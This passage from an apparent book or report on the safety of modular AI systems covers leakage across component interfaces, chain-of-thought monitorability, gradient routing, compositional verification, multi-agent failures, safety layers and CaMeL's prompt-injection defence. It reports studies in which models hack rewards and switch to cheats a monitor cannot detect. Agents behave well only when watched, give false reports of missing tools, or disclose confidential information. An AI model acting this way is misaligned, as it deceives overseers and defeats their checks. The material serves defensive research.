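A component can also do its assigned job while passing on extra information. Researchers have studied this in *concept bottleneck models*, which first describe an input in terms that people chose and then make a prediction from that description alone. For example, a medical model might report a tumour's grade before recommending a treatment. *Leakage* occurs when this description, which serves as the interface, carries information beyond what its labels name.

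Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this by training one network to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits. A second network then had to decide from those two reports whether the digit was odd or even. Since the true answer to both questions was always no, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

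The team had trained the first network on its own and frozen it, so no error signal crossed the interface. The information leaked because the reports were probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second network learned to use such differences. The probability of "4" correlated with the main way in which the images varied (−0.72), and that variation alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

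Joint training produced a larger leak in another test. The correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the interface had labelled fields for only two of them. A network that received correct values in those two fields scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because two values determine the answer only when they agree. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because training had put information about the third number into the fields for the other two. Adding a spare, unlabelled field did not solve the problem, because information about the third number did not reliably move there and the labelled fields remained contaminated.

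In 2025, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned leakage into a quantity that engineers can measure. For one field with true value c, reported value ĉ and final answer y, the leakage is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I again measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty in the answer before anyone sees the report. A positive value means that the report reveals more about the answer than the truth would.

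The same study shows that accuracy tests can miss a fault. Two models tested on simple three-dimensional shapes both scored 100% on their reports and their final answers. The researchers then replaced each model's reports with the true values. One model kept its full accuracy. The other had been trained with a tenth as much weight on correct reports, and its accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. This is the same test as editing the warehouse robot's state estimate by hand. The second model failed it because its final component depended on patterns that the true values do not contain. Failing this test proves a fault, but a model that passes may still leak.

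Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model when they removed useful fields from the interface. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 kinds when the receiving component was too simple for its task, because training then pushed part of that component's work back into the report. Subramanian's counter, in contrast, was too flexible and took over the work of the components before it. An engineer therefore has to match each component's capacity to its job, although for most real jobs nobody knows the right capacity beforehand.

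In medicine, this could mislead a doctor. The treatment for a cancer may depend on whether it has spread, which a description of one biopsy cannot express. A jointly trained model could store signs of spread in the tumour grade it reports. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change because the correction had also altered the stored information about spread.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be too inaccurate to use. In his example, a model that identified bird species from 22 labelled traits alone was right 47.6% of the time, while one that also used 500 unlabelled numbers was right 73.3% of the time. Both models reported the traits about equally well.

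The leaky model also responded properly when people corrected a trait, but only after a change to its training. Espinosa Zarlenga repeatedly substituted the true traits during training and penalised the wrong answers that followed, which taught the final component to use the labelled fields. On average, 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species then matched those of the restricted model, compared with 2.01 without the extra penalty. Two restricted models trained from different starting points shared 4.45.

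His result weakens the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It helps less with safety monitoring, because someone who reads the 22 traits still cannot tell what the other 500 numbers contributed, although they account for much of the accuracy. That may be acceptable when identifying birds, but in a planner, a dangerous reason for an action could be encoded in those 500 numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a model exploit misleading correlations, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks.

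Newer models differ widely in how much they leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so accuracy above chance points to information from elsewhere. An older model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. The new model showed no sign of leakage, even though it also represents how concepts depend on each other, which could have given information another way to leak. Both models are image classifiers rather than planners, but the test shows that a developer can check an interface for hidden content instead of trusting its labels.

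### Text, symbols and vectors

The format of an interface limits how much hidden information it can carry. If a robot reports distances up to 20 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, each report has about 200 possible values and carries less than 8 bits. An ordinary 32-bit number can carry much more in its last digits. Rounding would leave less room for other information, but the perception component could still report a phone user at 1.4 metres. Many coarse fields together can also carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no fields could reveal a surprising amount about simple images.

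Language models usually exchange text. If a model chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000, one fragment carries at most about 17 bits. The internal vector the model uses to make that choice might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Developers would like components to exchange vectors directly because vectors can hold so much more than text, though most of that capacity may go unused.

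Drexler argues that plans have to be readable because other components must act on them. This is convincing when the next component is a person or ordinary software with a fixed input format. But another learned component only needs a plan it can use, and two networks can learn to exchange vectors that no person understands.

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents pass each other a language model's internal vectors instead of written messages. Their system outperformed both a single agent and a model fine-tuned to reason in writing, and it worked even between different models. An additional trained step compressed the messages. The team calls this a feasibility study, so it does not establish that vectors would outperform text in a large commercial system.

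Sending internal state instead of text is expected to improve speed as well as quality. An agent that sends text has to turn its internal state into words, which the next agent has to turn back into an internal state. Liu's survey of this research, *Beyond tokens* (2026), adds that a short text message may leave out uncertainty and alternative hypotheses. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that transferring internal state can substantially cut the overhead of text, and that agents can send only selected parts of that state while largely preserving performance on reasoning, knowledge and programming tasks.

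In Drexler's structure, people choose among the plans. But a developer could show them a written version and give the task agents the vectors. People would then approve one plan while the system carried out another, and ordinary performance training would not make the two match. Drexler's argument therefore requires that the task agents receive no instructions except the text people approve.

### Written reasoning as an interface

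Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text works as an interface between earlier and later stages of the same model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons why monitors can learn something from this text.

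A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve hard tasks. In a Transformer, the network design behind most language models, information can move from a late layer back to an early one only through the words the model has written, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too. Monitors have caught models writing phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

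Neither reason guarantees that the written reasoning is complete. A harmful step might be short enough for the network to compute without writing it down, so that only harmless reasoning appears in the text. The model could also use ordinary words with private meanings, although training on human text makes this less likely by default.

Joint training threatens this interface much as it threatens the robot's distance report. When developers reward only the final answer, the written reasoning changes in whatever way improves that answer, and with enough training it may stop being readable English. If they reward the reasoning for looking safe, they may teach the model to leave out the incriminating parts. Korbak and colleagues point out that even rewarding a pleasant final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures that reason in vectors could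 remove the need for written reasoning.

Developers can at least track the damage to written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score it for *legibility*, or how easily a reader can follow it, and *coverage*, or how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. By October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) had reported that recent leading models could do so much without written reasoning that the future of such monitoring was in doubt. If the written reasoning adds no information about a model's behaviour beyond what the prompt reveals, it cannot help any monitor, however capable.

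In the same paper, training aimed directly at monitorability made written reasoning more informative, both in models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and in models where it had not. It is not yet known whether the improvement survives later training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Engineers who use text as an interface between modules would therefore have to measure how informative it is again after every round of training.

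### Training components apart

The simplest remedy is to train each component on its own job and freeze it before training the next. Engineers can also place a *stop-gradient* at the interface between two components, which lets the perception component's distance reports reach the planner but blocks the planner's error signal from passing back. Either method prevents the perception component from learning to adjust its reports to suit the planner.

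Neither prevents the planner from exploiting patterns already in those reports, which is how the odd-or-even network reached 69%. A stricter version trains the receiving component on true values instead of the sender's reports, and rounds the reports when the system is in use. This closes most of the channel, but it can greatly reduce performance when the interface lacks important fields. The bird classifier restricted in this way was nearly 26 percentage points less accurate than the leaky one, and the robot arm that received only position reports never fitted its block into the cube.

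Designers can also use leakage to find concepts they have left out. If a component performs much better with unrounded reports than with rounded ones, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that experts reconsider the list of concepts. In the warehouse, engineers might find that the distance field carried information about phones and add a separate field for attention. The new field keeps some of the benefit in a form that people can read, although someone has to label the new examples and test the field.

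### Gradient routing

Training components apart requires engineers to divide the system beforehand. *Gradient routing* creates a division inside one network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. In a simple version, each weight w changes by

−η·m(x)·dE/dw,

where η sets the size of the step and m(x) is 1 if this weight may learn from example x and 0 if it may not. The network can still use all its weights to produce an answer.

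One experiment used it to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with digits 0 to 4 routed to the first half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the second. A separate network that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every lower digit. Ordinary training does not produce this division, and even a compressor trained on only one group of digits encodes the other group quite well.

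Another experiment resembles the problem of an evaluator who can see only some outcomes. An agent moving around a small grid was supposed to go to diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the trainers could only sometimes see which it had reached, and the agent could tell when they could see. Under ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when watched and to head for nearby ghosts when unwatched. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the observed diamond episodes to one component and the observed ghost episodes to another, then used only the diamond component. With 5% of squares under observation, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

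The method often captures more than the labelled examples. In a language model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small region and later deleted it. After brief repair training and retraining on two virology examples, the model's error was still 0.182 higher than before on virology text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 routed items from the error measurement made little difference. The researchers call this effect *absorption*. Once a region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it for related examples, which reduces the pressure during training to learn the feature elsewhere.

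Routing certain knowledge to a removable region of a model could help when a general model has a narrow role, since the role does not limit what the model knows. If developers had routed knowledge of software attacks this way, they could delete that region before assigning the model to read labels. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Only designated experts learn from hazardous text, while the others learn to handle general text without the designated ones.

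In the first version, general performance fell in proportion to how much text the researchers routed, and results depended heavily on which text and which region they chose. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The improved method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million word fragments of training text, about seven times as many as after a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. Leakage into the rest of the network fell as models grew, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

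Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to cheating. Their model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target value, and it also returned the test for checking its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule against reusing numbers, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only the first method.

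When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model stopped using that trick and instead removed the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With routing, flagged attempts kept their reward but changed only a removable set of weights, so the model gained nothing by switching to a trick the monitor would miss. Before the researchers removed those weights, the model used the visible trick in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's success rate on honest problems was still about 16 percentage points higher than at the start.

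The main model in this experiment had 8 billion weights. The researchers also trained it on a second set of tasks where the cheats were impossible, which helped it work properly without the removable part. Developers may not have such a set for every job. Absorption also works only if the monitor recognises some examples of the bad behaviour and those examples are similar enough to the ones it misses.

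### What the remedies leave unreadable

Routing shows where a network stores something but not how the network uses it. OpenAI took a different approach in November 2025 with *sparse networks*, which are trained to keep only a small fraction of their possible connections so that researchers can trace individual computations. This makes the inside of a component more readable, which the other remedies aren't designed to do.

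| Remedy | What people still cannot read |
|---|---|
| Training components separately | The calculation inside each component, and any extra detail in unrounded reports |
| Blocking the error signal | What the receiving component infers from accidental patterns |
| Supervising each component's output | How the component behaves on inputs unlike the labelled ones |
| Training written reasoning to be informative | Reasoning that the model can do without writing |
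| Gradient routing | How the located knowledge works, and whatever nobody thought to route |
| Sparse networks | The meaning of a computation that has no simple human description, even when every connection is visible |

Engineers do not need every part of the system to be equally readable. For example, if the component that can stop the motors reads the laser scanner directly, information hidden in the planner's report can still influence where the robot goes, but not whether it must stop.

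## Why safe components can make an unsafe system

A simple example shows that a system can be unsafe even if every component keeps to its assigned job and passes every test that engineers give it. The fifth claim in the safety case, that a system built from such components is safe, is therefore false as a general rule. Under certain conditions, though, engineers can prove that it holds for a particular system.

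### Two harmless abilities

A company might use one component to read customer records and answer questions from staff, and another to email people outside the company. It forbids sharing customer details with outsiders. Neither component can leak them alone, because the first can't contact outsiders and the second has no access to the records. But if the first can pass text to the second, the system can email customer details to outsiders.

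*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states this as a theorem. The paper describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form S → T, meaning that a system with every capability in S also gains those in T. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the system can gain from it by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears.

For the company, let R be reading records, D drafting text that contains customer details, M sending outside email, and L the forbidden leak. There are two rules:

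{R} → {D} and {D, M} → {L}.

The closures are:

- cl({R}) = {R, D}, because the second rule also needs M;
- cl({M}) = {M}, because no rule starts from M alone;
- cl({R, M}) = {R, M, D, L}, because the first pass adds D and the second adds L.

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. One example is enough to prove this, and Spera's has two capabilities u₁ and u₂, a forbidden result f, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Neither capability triggers the rule alone, so {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, but their union {u₁, u₂} is unsafe because its closure contains f.

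Safe components can make an unsafe system only if some rules require several capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, any forbidden result could be traced back, step by step, to a single starting capability. At least one component would have that capability, so testing the components separately would reveal the problem.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have studied the same effect in systems of if–then rules since the 1970s, and security researchers have long known that attackers can combine individually harmless permissions. He presents the application to AI agents as his contribution, and a provisional patent covers his methods.

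He also measured how common joint dependencies are in 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools. In 42.6% of the tasks, at least one step needed two or more capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% for the 500 tasks from the ToolBench collection and 36.5% for the 400 from TaskBench. Software inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and people checked a tenth of those tasks. These are ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so the figures show that joint dependencies are common in agents' work but don't measure how often they lead to harm.

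Spera goes further, writing that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". This is true only if the designer does not change the connections between components. The company example included an unstated channel, C, from the reader to the mailer. If the second rule is {D, M, C} → {L} and the designer removes C, then cl({R, M}) = {R, M, D}, and the system is safe with both components unchanged. Drexler's preference for few, narrow interfaces therefore makes sense as a way to prevent this failure as well as collusion.

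The time needed to compute a closure grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list, so engineers can repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a tool. Completing the list is much harder, because engineers can list the tools and permissions that ordinary software grants, but not everything a general model might do with them. For example, if the reader also has a calendar tool, it could put customer details in an invitation to an outside guest. Unless someone has written a rule for that, the calculation will wrongly classify the system as safe.

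Developers of AI agents already face dangerous combinations of this kind. According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that combining untrusted text with powerful tools increases the damage from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A model can do little harm if it reads a hostile web page but has no tools, or if it has tools but reads only trusted text.

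### Proving that a pair is safe

Engineers can sometimes prove that two components are safe together without analysing the whole system at once. The method is called *assume–guarantee reasoning*. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives its simplest rule, which has two premises:

1. Component M₁ has property P whenever its inputs meet condition A.
2. Component M₂ always meets condition A.

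It follows that M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

In the warehouse, let P be the property that the robot never moves within 1.5 metres of a person. M₁, a motor controller, brakes when the reported distance to the nearest person is below 4.7 metres. Condition A is that M₂, the perception component, reports every person ten times a second and never overstates a distance by more than 0.3 metres. The robot drives at up to 2 metres per second and needs one second and one metre to stop, and people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second.

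In the worst case, the last report before braking gives a distance just above 4.7 metres when the person is actually 4.4 metres away. In the tenth of a second before the next report, the robot and the person move 0.35 metres closer together. While the robot brakes, it covers 1 metre and the person covers 1.5. That leaves 4.4 − 0.35 − 2.5 = 1.55 metres between them, so the first premise holds.

The rule is valid because connecting the components doesn't give either of them new behaviour. The perception component does nothing in the pair that it couldn't do alone, so by the second premise its reports meet condition A. The controller therefore receives only reports that the first premise covers, and P follows. This reasoning fails if the components affect each other outside the interface. For example, if the motors shake the camera, the perception component may make errors that it never made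 on the test bench.

Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *Trust by design*, apply the same approach to a longer chain, a company's refund department with six components. They prove one small property of each component, for example that every received claim gets a decider, and combine these into a proof that the department eventually approves or rejects every claim. The proof is short because people wrote the specification of every component.

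The example still has a gap. The component that assigns deciders needs an eligible member of staff to be free, but the final formula leaves this condition out. Another rule forbids staff from deciding their own claims. If the only person authorised to handle an article asks for a refund on it, nobody can decide the claim. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they can break the promise that every claim gets an answer.

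Learned components make the second premise much harder to prove. To prove that the perception component reports every person, engineers would need an exact definition of which camera images contain a person. They trained a network because they couldn't write that definition. Correct results on a million test images are good evidence that the network usually meets condition A, but they don't prove that it will on the next image. For a component that writes plans or judges whether a customer is upset, it may be impossible even to state condition A precisely.

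In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues leave the perception network out of the analysis and use software to calculate the weakest condition on its outputs that would keep the rest of the system safe. Engineers no longer have to guess the condition, and it is no stricter than safety requires. They can also use it to train and test the network, or to monitor it in operation. The method doesn't prove that the network will meet the condition, so the second premise remains open until someone proves it or a monitor detects a violation.

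### Accidents in which nothing broke

The warehouse proof also depends on how fast people move, which no component controls. Someone running at 3 metres per second could reach the robot before it stopped, even if the controller and the perception component both worked as specified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that such cases show why safety is a property of the whole system. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable components can still cause an accident if the specifications are incompatible or don't match real conditions. She treats safety as a control problem. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent, work out which actions could cause them, and set limits on each part of the system, including its operators and managers. Whether an action is dangerous depends on the situation. Stopping is usually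 safe for a warehouse robot, but not if the robot blocks a fire exit during an alarm.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators concluded that a false touchdown signal had most probably caused the software to shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. When the landing legs unfolded high above the surface, the movement could make their sensors briefly signal a touchdown, which the software would store. Testing the sensors and the software against their own specifications would have found nothing wrong, because the sensors responded to movement as expected and the software's written requirements didn't include ignoring early signals.

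Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a similar failure in a company's question-answering system. One component searched for relevant documents, and another wrote answers from them. A scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for turning documents into lists of numbers, but the old model still converted the users' questions. The search component kept returning the usual number of documents, but most were irrelevant. The writing component turned them into fluent answers. Nobody investigated until nine days later, after a user complained.

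One collection of 150 incidents includes 97 from open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. In 51% of them, the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The collection covers only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so it can't show whether single models fail silently less often.

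In tests on one six-component system, checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of silent failures before they reached users. Strict data formats at the interfaces prevented 92% of failures caused by mismatched formats, but they wouldn't have caught the problem with the index, because a list of numbers from the wrong model can still have the right format.

Nowaczyk, who regards reliability as mainly a matter of architecture, thinks that systems with a fast reactive layer and a slow planning layer usually fail because of poor coordination, such as unclear authority, rather than because one layer fails. He gives no counts, but others have counted failures in systems of language-model agents.

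### What went wrong in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems whose agents shared work such as writing software or solving mathematics problems. Six experts helped develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then used the list to label 1,642 records of the agents' work. The systems failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are less useful than the causes of failure, because they come from different tests and from models that are now well out of date.

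The study puts about 44% of the failures under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents and 24% under verification. These categories don't separate structural faults from faults in a single component. For example, "system design" includes repeating finished steps, which an agent working alone can also do. The table regroups the 14 kinds of failure by where the fault lies.

| Where the fault lies | Kinds of failure | Share |
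|---|---|---|
| One component's own work | Repeating steps (15.7%), acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%) | 50.9% |
| Work passed between components | Not asking for missing information (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another component's input (1.9%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%), withholding information (0.9%) | 13.3% |
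| Stopping and checking | Not recognising when to stop (12.4%), checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 35.9% |

A wrong check is a failure of one component, while a missing check or an unclear stopping rule is mostly a fault in the structure. By that division, about 60% of the failures came from single components and 40% from the structure. Some cases could be classified either way, since an agent may ignore a clear stopping rule.

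A better structure can also prevent some failures that begin in one component. When Cemri and colleagues redesigned parts of the systems, the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points in one trial and 15.6 in another.

The share of failures that are structural differs greatly between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports manual counts of failures in three systems. In AutoGen-Code, about half were structural: 34% came from dividing the task badly and 17% from running out of rounds. The rest were incorrect code. In SWE-Agent, which repairs software, every failure was a mistake in finding the right place to edit, making the edit or writing the code. The samples were small, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 29 failures for AutoGen-Code and 39 for SWE-Agent.

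All such counts depend on judgement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, because they make different assumptions about how the agents should have done the task. Language-model judges also miss faults. *MASIF* (2026) used one to look for faulty steps in 1,828 records, and when two people rechecked 45 of them, they found 21 faults that the judge had missed.

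Most of these failures wasted time or produced a wrong answer without hurting anyone, and the counts leave out failures that nobody notices during the task. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers faults in a working agent system that triggered no alarm and were discovered hours to months later. For both reasons, it is risky to treat the task-failure figures as measures of safety.

More recent models still rarely check each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own files and tools. The study found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one scenario, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool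 was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. A false report like this could stop the other agents from trying again.

Some failures happened even though a component had done its safety job. In a software release task, one agent flagged a package as malicious and marked it "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway because the structure gave the first agent no power to stop the release. In another case, a customer's agent and a supplier's agent agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information while reaching it.

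The structure also prevented harm in some scenarios. Agents instructed to deceive couldn't distort a sealed-bid auction, because its rules gave the item to the highest authorised bid. Agents also reliably caught errors when the procedure included an automatic comparison that they couldn't skip. Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occurred but not how often, and their agents sometimes had opposing interests, unlike components built to serve one operator. But the blocked package is a direct warning for modular designs, because a critic protects the system only if its veto is binding.

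### What engineers can check now

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety in language-model agents. Two of the systems it covers check safety *compositionally*, meaning that engineers write separate rules for memory, tool calls and human approval, check each group on its own, and then combine the results. They can change one group without rechecking everything.

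One of these systems, AgentProof, checks every path through the diagram of an agent workflow before the workflow runs. It works with four popular toolkits and takes less than a second for diagrams of up to 5,000 steps. In a test on 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, and 55% broke a rule that a human must approve certain actions. The sample is small, but no test of the individual models would have revealed that a workflow lacked an approval step.

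Current verification and enforcement systems are best at checking tool use and the order of actions, such as logging in before opening an account. Of the seven that Dantas and colleagues compare, only one even partly checks whether an account number or password that an agent supplies is genuine, and only AgentProof even partly covers systems with several agents. Checking each agent separately misses collusion, errors that spread from one agent to the next, and trust that one agent passes on to another.

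AgentProof and similar tools also need a finite diagram drawn up beforehand. A modular system can supply one when people fix its structure, which is an advantage over agents that divide up the work as they go.

A proof can also correctly show that a plan follows the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do much better, but a checker given a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning will still approve unsafe plans.

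For learned components, the most dependable proofs assume almost nothing about the model. AgentVerify, the second compositional system, places the language model inside a fixed set of states and allows for unpredictable answers. In assume–guarantee terms, condition A becomes "the component may output anything", which every component meets, so the rest of the system has to be safe whatever the model produces. In the company example, if ordinary software controls the only outside connection, engineers could prove that no email leaves without a person's approval, but not that the person will notice a customer's details in the text.

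## Fixed safety layers around learned components

A proof that assumes nothing about the learned components has to rely on another part of the system, usually a *safety layer*, which is a small fixed component that can block or replace the actions of the rest of the system. Perception, planning and even most of the evaluators can then be learned and unreadable, because engineers try to verify only the safety layer. Unlike a guardrail objective inside a planner, a safety layer still works when the planner doesn't account for it.

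### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known safety layer is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture of 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it by pairing Bubble Sort, which is slow but simple enough to verify, with a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify. The fast program works through a verified interface that lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a simple check confirms the order in one pass through the list. If the list is out of order, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place.

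It is easy to check that a list is in order, but there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command would produce. The system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a learned component, proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts the state that would follow.
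3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The switch has to act while recovery is still possible, which is often well before anything looks wrong.

Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller has to be able to fly the aircraft, since an aircraft cannot stop in midair.

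The unverifiable component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients control a pump that gives them painkillers, and the pump has to be safe however often they press the button.

Engineers have to verify three properties. Faults in the advanced controller must not corrupt the switch or the simple controller, the simple controller must always run on time, and it must work despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. None of these depends on how good the advanced controller is, so a developer could replace a learned planner with a newer model and keep the proof.

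### Stopping the warehouse robot

Suppose a learned planner drives the warehouse robot towards a rack. The simple controller can only brake. It slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second, after a delay of 0.1 seconds. From a speed of v metres per second, the robot needs

0.1v + v²/(2 × 2) metres

to stop. At 2 metres per second, that is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres, so the switch has to hand over to the simple controller at least 1.2 metres from the rack.

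The switch must also check what the next command would do. At 1 metre per second the robot can stop in 0.35 metres, so it is safe half a metre from the rack. But if the planner then commands 1.5 metres per second, the stopping distance would rise to 0.71 metres, so the switch must reject the command.

Now suppose the perception component overstates the distance by 0.3 metres. When it reports 1.2 metres, the rack is really 0.9 metres away. The robot covers 0.2 metres before the brakes take hold, which leaves 0.7 metres. Its speed v on reaching the rack is given by

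v² = 2² − 2 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.2, so v ≈ 1.1 metres per second.

The robot hits the rack at more than half its original speed, even though the switch and the brakes worked exactly as specified.

In this example, an error of e metres, up to 1 metre, results in an impact speed of 2√e metres per second. Even with an error of 3 centimetres, the robot hits the rack at 0.35 metres per second. If the distance is right but a wet floor reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot hits the rack at 1 metre per second.

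Engineers can add a margin to the switching distance. If the perception component never overstates distances by more than 0.3 metres, switching at a reported 1.5 metres restores the guarantee. But that limit is an assumption about a learned component, and no margin helps if the component misses the rack entirely. The switch is safer if it reads the laser scanner directly. The proof then depends on the scanner, the brakes and the floor, which engineers can measure and inspect, rather than on the planner or the perception component.

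Simplex also requires engineers to describe the recoverable states. This is feasible for distances and speeds, but many of an office agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed by a backup controller. A safety layer for such an agent therefore has to restrict its actions beforehand.

### Fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything

An ordinary language-model agent is open to prompt injection because it decides on each step after reading the results of the previous one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, guards against this by dividing the agent into components. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe the design:

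- A *privileged planner* sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
- A *quarantined model* reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It can supply values that the plan asks for, but it cannot add or change steps.
- An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

If a user wants a meeting added to a calendar, the plan might be to find the right email, extract the date and create an entry. The quarantined model supplies the date. The interpreter runs only the steps in the plan, whatever else the email contains.

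This property, called *control flow integrity*, means that the planner alone determines which operations can run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee holds even if the quarantined model is completely unreliable, much as Sha's sorting system tolerates any fast program. It does not ensure that the values are correct. The quarantined model could return the wrong date, or answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly and cause the program to take the wrong branch.

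CaMeL has a second set of checks to control the flow of data, which filter each tool call according to the data's origin and context (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). For example, a company could forbid the agent to put anything from its customer records in a message to an outside address. The paper also points out a weakness in the plans, which are written in a restricted form of the Python programming language. Some of Python's features make programs hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will go.

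Fixing the plan in advance causes the most difficulty when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has no access to what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this task by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. A plan might include a check for a cookie banner, with separate steps for each result. The plans for computer use averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on simpler tasks with well-defined tools. About half of each computer-use plan went unused in any one run.

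On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. If an ordinary agent completed 70% of the tasks, the isolated one would complete no more than about 40%. The design improved the performance of smaller open-source models by up to 19%, perhaps because planning for problems in advance helps them.

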